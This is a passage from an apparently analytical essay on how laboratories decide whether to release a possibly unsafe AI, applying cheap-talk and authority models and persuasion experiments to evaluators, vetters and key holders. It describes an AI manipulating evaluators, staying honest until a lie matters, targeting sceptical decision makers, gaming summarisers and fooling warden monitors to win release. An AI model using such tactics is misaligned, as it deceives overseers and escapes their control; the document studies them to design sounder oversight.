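At q = 0.1 the evaluators are much harder to sway, and the fuller summary is safer only if r is below about 0.07. It is safer at every value of q as long as the AI's case persuades a reader less than about five-eighths as often as it persuades the evaluators in conversation. If the key holders catch only a tenth of the corrupted recommendations instead of half, that fraction falls to one-eighth. The length of the summary should therefore depend mainly on how good the key holders are at checking and how much less persuasive an AI's case is in writing than in conversation. A key holder who is a busy executive with no technical training may be better off with the grade.

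The laboratory can also partly avoid the trade-off, because the inequality applies only while all the key holders' information comes through the evaluators. If the vetter reruns a sample of the tests, or a second team that never reads the first team's report examines the AI, the key holders get information unaffected by the first evaluators' mistakes. Either check takes more work than editing a report, and the second team is a new target for the AI.

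### Messengers with aims of their own

So far the people in the chain have made mistakes but had no stake in the outcome. Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which everyone reasons well but some have a stake. They call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can verify it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the basic result that if the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, no equilibrium conveys any information. An AI that wants release whether or not it is safe is a sender of this kind. The key holders should give its assurances no weight, however many honest people relay them, and can learn only from what the evaluators find out by other means.

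*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) examines messages that must pass through a chain of people, each of whom may want to influence the final decision. In equilibria where nobody chooses messages at random, which the paper considers first, intermediaries cannot improve the information that gets through, and their order makes no difference. The more an intermediary's aims differ from the decision maker's, the fewer outcomes are possible. A vetter who badly wants the AI released can therefore make the report as uninformative as an evaluator who wants the same thing can.

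*Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) contains an example useful for designing such a chain. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the decision maker wants to choose an action that matches it. The sender knows the truth and wants an action 0.1 higher. Because of this bias, the sender can credibly reveal only whether the truth is below or above 0.3. The decision maker then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65.

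Now suppose a messenger stands between them and wants the action to be 0.8 higher than the truth. When the sender reports "low", the truth is 0.15 on average, so the messenger's ideal action is 0.95. An action of 0.65 is closer to that than 0.15 is, so the messenger reports "high". The decision maker expects this and ignores the messenger. But suppose the sender tells two such messengers, who report separately, and the decision maker chooses 0 whenever their reports disagree. Both messengers like 0 least of all the actions, so neither can gain by lying alone, and the sender's information reaches the decision maker despite the messengers' large biases.

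For a laboratory, this suggests having two evaluators report separately to the key holders, who refuse release if the reports disagree. The rule would work well against an evaluator who would earn a bonus when the AI goes on sale, but only because each evaluator expects the other to tell the truth. If the AI has convinced both evaluators with the same argument, their reports will agree and the rule will not trigger a refusal.

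Ambrus and colleagues also found that none of their simple conclusions hold once people choose some messages at random. Alonso and Rantakari (2022) note in *The art of brevity* that chains of this kind can then do better than direct communication, largely because of noise. Noise can help when a sender who partly shares the decision maker's aims would otherwise hold back for fear of how the decision maker will react to a clear message. It helps little when the sender wants release in every case.

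The order of people in the chain matters differently in Mahzoon's model, where each person commits in advance to a rule for what they will pass on, and those further up know the rule. When the decision is between two actions, a few pivotal people determine how much information arrives. A president who can choose the last person in the chain, the vice president, should choose someone pivotal, because everyone lower down then has to take account of what the vice president will let through.

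In the AI case, the vetter plays the role of the vice president. The key holders therefore have a reason to appoint the vetter themselves rather than leave the choice to the head of the team that built or tested the AI. The laboratory also has a reason to fix the reporting rules before testing begins, since the advantage depends on people being bound by them. Mahzoon also found that two people in the chain with sharply opposed preferences can leave the decision maker with no information. A laboratory that tries to balance an enthusiastic evaluator with a hostile vetter may therefore end up with reports from which the key holders learn nothing.

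The AI might aim its argument at someone other than the evaluator. A talk at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, also titled *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, identified two natural strategies for someone at the bottom of a hierarchy, which are to persuade the person immediately above or to persuade whoever in the hierarchy is hardest to persuade. An AI that understood the arrangement could build its case for the most sceptical key holder and use the evaluators only to pass it on.

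These results should be applied to AI with some caution, because they assume that nobody is fooled and that the decision maker knows what each messenger wants and discounts the message accordingly. The messengers distort the truth because they have different aims, and those aims stay fixed. An AI could change what a messenger believes or wants partway through, without the key holders noticing. The models are therefore a better guide to ordinary conflicts of interest inside a laboratory than to manipulation by the AI. Those conflicts are real, since a company that has spent a great deal on an AI will employ many people who would like it released.

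### Who really decides

Key holders can sign off on a release without being in control of the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate investigate several possible projects. The boss has probability E of learning enough to judge them, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal because she might choose something worse on her own.

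The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. If key holders learn enough to judge for themselves 20% of the time (E = 0.2) and evaluators 90% of the time (e = 0.9), the evaluators make 72% of the decisions, even though the laboratory's rules give them no power to release anything.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss checks a subordinate's work less closely when she has too many people to oversee, when he is well informed, when she thinks his interests match hers, and when the decision is urgent. If she trusts him enough, she approves without checking. Most of these conditions hold in a laboratory before a product launch. Key holders are therefore most likely to approve an able and loyal evaluator's report without checking it, and such an evaluator would also be valuable to an AI looking for someone to present its case to them.

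Adding a second key holder can make this worse. When several owners share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate and can hope that another will. When superiors have different aims, though, each may have more reason to investigate instead of relying on the others. Two key holders from the same department might together check less carefully than one would alone. A key holder from outside the company would probably help.

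A subordinate may also withhold information that would help the boss investigate. In the model, he does this when he expects an informed boss to choose something the subordinate likes much less than his own proposal. An evaluator who has come to believe that the AI deserves its freedom, and who expects the key holders to refuse if they look closely, has the same incentive to make it hard for them to investigate.

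The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because releasing an unsafe AI could be far worse than doing nothing. In the basic model, the subordinate's proposal never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing would, so it makes sense for an uninformed boss to approve it. Aghion and Tirole consider harmful projects in a footnote, where they assume the subordinate has hard information, which the boss can verify immediately and at no cost. An uninformed boss can then still use her authority by refusing to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project.

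This may be the paper's most practical idea for key holders. They can keep some real authority without knowing as much as the evaluators if they refuse by default and specify beforehand what evidence would change their minds. The evidence has to be hard, which rules out statements like "after forty hours I came to trust it" but can include a log of test results. A log is hard evidence only of how the AI behaved in the tests, so the key holders still have to judge how well that predicts its behaviour after release.

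The key holders could also check too much. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate puts less effort into finding things out when the boss is likely to overrule him. Evaluators who expect the key holders to redo everything may become careless, which would be a problem because the system depends on somebody examining the AI closely.

The evaluator may also collude with the party it evaluates. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information passed up the hierarchy. In the kind of model he introduced, a worker knows how easy the job is, but the owner does not and relies on a supervisor's report. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. Reporting this proof would cost the worker money, so the worker offers the supervisor a share of the money saved by hiding it. The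 supervisor cannot forge evidence but can claim to have found none.

In most laboratories, an AI has no money to share with an evaluator, but it can help with difficult work or be pleasant company for forty hours. The formal model's focus on omission is also justified, because key holders seldom notice what a summary leaves out.

The standard remedies are to pay the supervisor more for the evidence than the worker would pay to hide it, or to reduce what the worker gains from hiding it. A laboratory could reward evaluators for the faults they document. It could also release an AI in small, reversible steps, so that the AI gains little from any single favourable report. Small steps are dangerous if nobody tracks their combined effect, as the bureaucratic gatekeeper's game showed.

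Neither remedy fits an evaluator who has sincerely come to side with the AI. There is no bribe to outbid, and although a reward for evidence of danger may keep them looking, they will tend to explain away what they find. A better safeguard works whatever the evaluator's motive. For example, the laboratory can settle the list of tests before anyone talks with the AI. If the report then omits some of them, the vetter can ask for the missing results without first deciding whether the evaluator is dishonest or sincerely convinced.

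## Experiments on AI persuasion in direct conversation

In the formal model, the value of an evaluator's recommendation depends heavily on q, the chance that an unsafe AI sways the evaluators who talk with it. Nobody has measured q for people deciding whether to release an AI. But researchers have measured how often AI systems change people's opinions, purchases and decisions about access to files, which gives a rough idea of how susceptible an evaluator is to persuasion.

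### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people on the receiving end. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change unrelated to persuasion.

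In each skilled group of human persuaders, the best four won prizes of between £250 and £1,000. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten positions, picking those they expected to argue best.

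| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of practice, in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

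The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, while the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a debater, shifted them by an estimated 9.9.

The results for people who initially opposed the position are more relevant here, because an evaluator presumably starts out opposed to a hasty release. Of these people, 48% supported the position after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. But they were paid online participants giving opinions on government policy, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. A 15-minute conversation would probably persuade a smaller share of evaluators.

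All the AI persuaders had instructions to persuade, but an AI might not need them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that talking with a model shifted people's opinions even when nobody had told the model to persuade them.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus and keep the rest. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

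When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. These results support making key holders wait before they decide, and they fit SoundLogic's second thoughts after the AI-box game. But they don't show how much of the effect fades in the first week, and a laboratory may not be willing to wait longer than that.

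### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote about 294 words and replied in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

First, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, down from 6.0.

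Then the researchers held the AI to human limits of about 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

The coached champion debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points. The AI restricted to short, slow messages shifted them just as much, keeping about 70% of its persuasive effect. The result therefore doesn't show that these limits make an AI safe for an evaluator to talk with.

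The drop probably happened because the AI had room for fewer claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

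This explanation calls for some caution. The researchers changed length and speed together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that emphasizing information does not always make models more persuasive. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they confirmed that AI systems persuade better than campaign advertisements. But when they told models to rely on information, Claude and Grok became more persuasive and GPT became less persuasive. With GPT-4.1, the effect on people's support for a policy fell from about 17 percentage points to 13.

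A laboratory could still cap the length of an AI's messages with almost no downside, at least in interviews. Evaluators sometimes need long outputs, such as code or experimental plans, but the laboratory could send these to people who test them without talking to the AI.

The cap would give less protection to an evaluator who spends forty hours with the AI. The restricted AI made roughly two claims per message, so it would reach the unrestricted AI's 37 claims after about 20 messages, or perhaps an hour. If persuasion depends on the total number of claims, the whole evaluation needs a cap as well as each message. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect builds up this way.

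Very short exchanges can also be persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In their first experiment, a typical conversation with the AI had about six messages and took little more than a minute. In a later experiment, the AI argued against each student's correct answer. Students were 95% sure of that answer on average, but the AI talked 42% of them into the wrong one. When students saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer, 17% adopted it.

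The hint worked about two-fifths as often as the conversation. In the formal model, that ratio makes a fuller summary safer than a bare grade if key holders catch half of the corrupted recommendations, but not if they catch only a tenth. The hint gave no reasons, so a summary that repeats the AI's arguments would probably persuade more readers than the hint did. It should still persuade fewer than a conversation would, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an AI changes opinions more than reading a fixed message from one.

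### Knowing that the AI wants something

Evaluators have an advantage over most of these participants because they know they are dealing with an AI that may want to be released. Experiments on shopping suggest this knowledge protects people less than one might hope.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to count as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. When an AI assistant was told to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. The researchers warned another group that the assistant would promote certain products and labelled each one "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61.2%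 could be due to chance.

Disclosure did raise participants' average accuracy in picking out the promoted books, from 18% to 35%, although that is low for people who had seen the labels. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the labels but did not use them to judge the assistant's recommendations.

The assistants' methods may help explain this. The tactics most closely associated with success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal that a rival was described unfairly. The chemistry model used a similar approach when it argued that isolation was hazardous, and an evaluator watching for pleas to be released could easily miss that argument.

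Salvi and colleagues also told some assistants to hide their intent. This cut their success rate to 40.7%, but accuracy in spotting the promoted books fell to 9.5%. Vigilance may therefore help evaluators even if they never catch the AI, because an AI that has to be subtle persuades less. But the absence of obvious salesmanship doesn't show that the AI isn't trying to persuade them.

Learning afterwards which books were sponsored and how the assistant had promoted them also had little effect on whether participants wanted to keep their book. Participants could swap the book for $1, and only 30% to 39% kept it. After the researchers disclosed the sponsorship and the persuasion, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

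*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a larger effect from a more specific warning. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 participants out of views that most economists reject. Telling participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party made it 28% less persuasive. Participants who got this warning also wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer notice, which said that such models have biases that developers try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less.

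An evaluator might similarly do better with a specific warning, such as "this model gains internet access if you conclude that isolation is unsafe", than with a general reminder that AI can mislead. But ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and was arguing for the economists' consensus, so the people who resisted it were mostly resisting good arguments. Such suspicion could make evaluators dismiss the AI's true warnings as readily as its manipulative ones.

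### A second AI that warns the user

Evaluators need help telling manipulation from honest advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of help on 120 paid online participants. A second model, the warden, read each participant's conversation with the first model as it happened and sent the participant private notes about any suspected manipulation. The warden could not block or alter the first model's messages, and the participant still made the decision.

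Each participant made four decisions after talking with an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present, and what access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests. The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden also raised false alarms, and honest assistants' success fell by 8.6 percentage points.

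Of the four scenarios, the file-access one is closest to a decision about release. The coding assistant was helping the participant set up a simple website and needed access to the project's folder at most. The manipulative version asked, in a series of yes-or-no requests, for permission to read and change everything in the participant's home directory, which holds their personal files. The participant alone decided whether to grant it, as a lone gatekeeper would. The warden cut the manipulative assistant's success in this scenario by 39 points.

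It also made people less willing to give an honest assistant access that it had good reason to request. Most of them offered something narrower, such as uploading the particular file the assistant needed, rather than refusing outright. This is arguably better than either granting or refusing the full request, and a laboratory could encourage it by letting evaluators recommend limited permissions.

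If the study's numbers applied to evaluators, they would give a rough estimate of how much a warden helps key holders. Key holders who begin 70% sure that an AI is safe should be about 74% sure after a recommendation if q is 65.4%. If a warden lowers q to 30.4%, and the share of safe AIs that evaluators recommend falls by 8.6 percentage points, the key holders should be about 81% sure. That is a useful improvement, but 81% is still well below the 90% that cautious key holders might demand.

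The real benefit could be smaller, because a capable AI would make the warden's job harder than it was in the study. The manipulative model was told to keep each message to two to four sentences, and each conversation lasted at most 11 turns. Its general instructions did not mention a warden. An AI that knew about the warden could write for both the person and the warden, and might persuade the warden that its case was honest. In the hiring scenario, where the AI had to make a weaker candidate look better, the warden's effect was only 19 points and could have been chance. Judging whether an AI is safe to release seems more like judging a candidate than like noticing a request for an entire home directory.

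Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 14 scenarios with AI models playing the human. In one, an AI in a sealed environment tries to talk its safety operator into giving it unrestricted internet access. In another, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved test findings. Across all the scenarios, wardens cut the rate of successful manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even wardens much weaker than the manipulator helped. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice far more closely than real people did, so these figures don't reliably predict how a human operator would behave. No human participant faced either of the two scenarios about containment and release.

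### Professionals, training and weeks of contact

An AI can keep arguing for its answer even when experienced professionals question it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 management consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its answer, the model produced more statistics in support. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. The researchers recommend checking an AI's answers outside the conversation. Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If there was none, the model may have been defending a reasonable choice. The researchers' advice still seems sound, because an evaluator who asks an AI to justify its answer invites more persuasion.

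Training may help people resist persuasion a little. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played the part of a language model going through its training, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. An AI then asked both groups for money or steered them towards a hotel. Among 274 participants, the exercise lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The estimate is very uncertain, and the researchers tested people in the same session as the training, whereas an evaluator would need the effect to last for weeks.

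The evidence on longer contact is mixed. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people worked with an AI for a month to spot fake news. Their agreement with it rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, but their independent thinking did not measurably improve. Some of the extra agreement was probably justified, because the AI was helping them do better at the task. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), by contrast, trust fell slightly as people saw more misleading explanations, and runs of correct explanations were associated with higher trust.

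Jones and colleagues' results suggest that these changes depend on whether people find out who was right. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21% of them on the fifth question. When they never learned the answers, it persuaded 48%. This is a reason to give evaluators many questions whose answers the laboratory already knows.

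Such questions are much less useful against an AI that stays honest until it has an important reason to lie. The AI talked 67% of students out of a correct answer after they had seen it proved right four times, compared with 38% of students who had heard the same four correct answers without confirmation. An AI that wanted to be released could earn an evaluator's trust by being right about everything the evaluator can check, then use that trust to mislead them about how it would behave after release, which nobody can check beforehand.

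No experiment in this section had an AI try to persuade one chosen person in this way for weeks. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some manipulative models a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge, which did not reliably help. Their study was small, though, and a questionnaire reveals much less about a person than forty hours of conversation. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) publishes conversations from 770 Italians who each discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. Researchers could use these to check whether persuasion builds up gradually, at least on subjects like climate change.

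Real evaluators have more at stake than these participants and can consult colleagues, but they also talk with the AI for much longer. In the earlier example, key holders who wanted to be 90% sure that an AI was safe needed q to be below about 0.04, and these experiments don't justify assuming a figure that low. A laboratory should expect a capable AI to win over an evaluator sometimes, and design the rest of the arrangement accordingly.

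## Experiments on persuasion passed on by another person or a summary

If an AI persuades an evaluator, the key holders may still resist, because they get only a retelling of its case. The danger for them is second-hand persuasion, in which a person or text relays a message and changes the mind of someone who never met the persuader. Psychologists use transmission chains to study how messages travel. One person reads or hears the original and tells a second, who tells a third with only that account to go on, and so on. Frederic Bartlett, who pioneered the method around 1930, found that British participants gradually altered a Native American story to fit their own culture.

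### What survives a retelling

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier followed information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, through 15 chains of about ten people. Almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan before. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan's risks. The researchers then shut down the computer, and the first person discussed triclosan freely with the second, who then discussed it with the third, and so on.

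The researchers tracked the facts and the tone separately. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 facts and the second repeated 13 of them. Only three reached the end, all distorted, along with two claims that somebody had added along the way. The chains also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the facts that the first speaker in one chain mentioned were missing from the first speaker's account in another. For the tenth speakers, the figure was 87%.

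The researchers labelled each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. Their fitted curves imply that about 65% of the alarming statements and 51% of the reassuring ones remained after one retelling, and about 24% and 11% after nine. The message therefore became much shorter and, on balance, more worrying.

An AI's case for release might survive being passed on, even though alarm outlasted reassurance. An AI that wants to be released would presumably try to sound harmless, but the chemistry model presented its case as a warning about the dangers of isolation, and people might pass on a warning largely intact. The participants were also fairly worried about chemicals to begin with, at 0.65 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and people tended to adjust the message to suit their own view. In a laboratory where everybody hopes to launch the AI, reassurance could survive instead.

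In computer simulations based on the experiment, a neutral message passed through a long chain of like-minded people ended up expressing the opinion those people already held. A long enough chain would erase the AI's influence in the same way, but it would also erase the test results. A laboratory's chain is probably too short to erase either, because there is only a vetter between the evaluators and the key holders.

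Moussaïd and colleagues estimated that listeners moved about 45% of the way from their earlier opinion towards the tone of what they heard. If a key holder who is 70% sure that an AI is safe moved as far, a report that expressed complete certainty would raise their confidence to only about 84%. They would still refuse to release the AI if they wanted to be 90% sure. To reach 90%, they would have to move two-thirds of the way, which is plausible for someone who has relied on the evaluator for six years.

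The 45% estimate is shaky, though. The researchers asked about chemicals in general beforehand and about triclosan afterwards. They subtracted the first answer from both quantities they compared, which can produce a correlation even when the message has no influence. Amplification also varies with the messenger's state of mind. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reused the six articles, had participants write a message for the next person, and found that acute stress reduced the amplification.

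### When the messenger is knowledgeable

Evaluators write reports, know the subject and can look things up, so they should preserve facts better than people talking about triclosan. An experiment on political news supports this. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) first tracked how information changed as it passed from official reports to news outlets to other people. Carlson then randomly assigned a nationally representative sample to read either a news article or a message about it written by a participant in the first experiment. People who read the message learned significantly less than those who read the article.

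However, when the message came from someone knowledgeable who shared the reader's politics, readers learned the same facts they would have learned from the article, but still judged those facts differently.

A good evaluator is much like this ideal informant. Even if the vetter checked every number in the report and found no mistakes, the key holders could still form a different opinion than they would have from reading the test logs. That opinion isn't necessarily worse, since they also want an expert's judgement. But an evaluator whom the AI has persuaded passes on a judgement in the same way. WashU's *Through the Grapevine*, a university page on Carlson's later book, adds that news becomes more biased and more mobilising as people retell it, so a retelling can push its audience towards action while telling them less.

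Key holders could partly protect themselves by reading the test results and writing down their own estimate before they see the evaluators' verdict. This would not help if the evaluators had chosen which results to include, which is another reason to settle the list of tests in advance.

### Seeing another listener give in

A key holder who learns that a sceptical colleague now agrees with the AI may treat that as evidence for the AI's view. Psychologists call the tendency to align with other people's opinions the conformity effect. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested whether it also occurs when the other listener is an AI, in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*.

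In one experiment, 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that encouraged healthier eating. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener. Yuu first raised doubts. In two groups it accepted the argument in the third of five rounds, and in another it stayed unconvinced. Some participants also had a friendly five-round chat with Yuu beforehand. Everyone used a five-point scale to rate their eating habits before the conversation and, after it, the habits they would like to have.

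| Fellow listener | Attitude change compared with no fellow listener (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the argument, after a friendly chat | +0.27 | No |
| Accepted the argument, no earlier chat | −0.16 | No |
| Stayed unconvinced, after a friendly chat | −0.36 | Yes |

Participants shifted 0.63 points more when Yuu gave in after a friendly chat than when it held out after one. But the experiment doesn't establish that a convinced listener adds anything to what the persuader achieves alone. There is better evidence that a sceptical listener makes people harder to persuade. While Yuu was raising doubts, participants had been less accepting than people without a fellow listener, which may also explain why their acceptance jumped in the round when Yuu gave in.

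A convinced evaluator could well affect a key holder more than Yuu affected these participants. The evaluator is an expert with a reputation, and years of working together should build more trust than five rounds of small talk, which made a difference of 0.43 points when Yuu accepted the argument. But the key holder is not in the conversation and does not watch the AI persuade the evaluator. Giving key holders the full transcripts would remove that protection. Sasaki and Inaba cite an earlier experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. Reading a transcript in which a tough evaluator is slowly persuaded might have a similar effect.

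The finding about sceptics suggests that a laboratory should not let its evaluators merge their views into one report. If one evaluator remains unconvinced, the key holders should hear that directly from that person. But Yuu's doubts discouraged people from following what was probably good advice about food, and a dissenting evaluator could also discourage key holders from releasing a safe AI.

### Summaries written by language models

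A vetter who has to shorten a long document may ask a language model to do it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases.

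Outright reversals were rare, at 4% or less for every model, and most changes were to or from neutral. In the interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative text into a neutral one, and 7% to 9% did the opposite. For key holders, making a worrying test report sound neutral would be the worse mistake. Some of these changes may be errors by the classifying model, and the summarising models, such as GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama, are much less capable than current ones.

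In a later stage of the project, participants said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a model's summary and 52% of the time after reading the original review, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the experiment had only 70 participants and that the researchers had looked for examples of extreme reframing. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that models had changed the sentiment in 26.5% of cases. If each of those summaries had the full 32-point effect and the rest had none, the average effect would be about 8 points, and the true average is probably lower. The experiment is best read as evidence that readers don't correct for a slanted summary.

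Summaries may be most slanted in the cases that matter most. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides about AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries inflated sentiment most for poorly rated hotels and for hotels with few reviews. Part of the pattern may arise because a summary can hardly make a five-star hotel sound better than its reviews do. Still, an AI that had done badly in a small number of tests would be like a poorly rated hotel with few reviews.

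Repetition can also distort a summary. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries on Amazon give too much weight to fake reviews, because the systems look for themes that many reviews share and fake reviews resemble each other. An AI under evaluation could exploit this without addressing the summariser. If it made the same point about isolation in 30 of 40 sessions, a model summarising the transcripts might report that point as a main finding but would omit an odd answer that appeared once.

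Summaries of research can lose its caveats. In one example from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), a model turned a finding about government messages into advice on what officials should consider doing. Telling models to be accurate roughly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. If a third of summaries would otherwise have contained one, about half would with that instruction. The true increase in the odds could be anywhere from slight to more than threefold, but a vetter can't rely on asking for accuracy.

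A summary of a test report might turn "the AI refused in 97 of 100 tests" into "the AI refuses". Linguists call this kind of unqualified statement a generic. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently, and warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept. The evaluator, the summarising model and the key holder could therefore all agree on a sentence while each interpreting it differently.

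Evaluators may use a language model to draft the original report. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. Those who relied heavily on a language model took neither side 68.9% more often than those who wrote without one. An evaluator with strong doubts could end up sending the key holders a balanced discussion. Evaluators could read the final summary and attach a note if it misstates their view, but the note would also give an evaluator the AI has persuaded another chance to argue for release.

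### Adding reasons to a verdict

Even an accurate summary must give either a verdict alone or a verdict with reasons. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) compared the two with 320 online participants. Each participant read short descriptions of people and made 20 predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. An AI that was right roughly 70% of the time offered its own prediction. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

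The explanations did not make people's decisions measurably more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and appeared to raise reliance less than neutral ones did.

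These results suggest that a vetter who deletes the AI's exaggerations but keeps its reasoning may make its case more persuasive, because the exaggerations might have put readers off. They also bear on whether to give key holders a grade or a fuller summary, which depends partly on how good they are at checking. The explanations in this experiment used facts that participants could already see and seem to have made them worse at catching mistakes. If a laboratory lengthens its summary, it should therefore add mainly new evidence, such as test results, rather than arguments for the verdict.

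Participants learned the right answer after every decision, which should have helped them notice when the explanations were misleading. Key holders rarely get such feedback. But they have days to consider one decision, while most participants finished the whole task within 20 minutes.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment seems to have followed an argument from an AI, through an evaluator and a summary, to the person who makes the decision. One of the closest, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), measures how influence spreads among language models that discuss policy statements, but it had no human participants.

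This leaves open how well an AI could prepare its case for retelling. The triclosan chains began with ordinary articles that nobody had designed to survive ten conversations. An AI that knew about the key holders could look for one short, memorable claim and repeat it often. It would not matter that more than half of the facts disappeared in the first retelling, as long as that claim remained.

It's also unclear what a persuaded evaluator would write. Yuu announced its change of mind because the researchers had instructed it to. A real evaluator might hide the change, or might write that the AI had talked them into it, which would make any competent key holder suspicious. An evaluator uneasy about having changed sides might even write a harsher report than the AI deserved.

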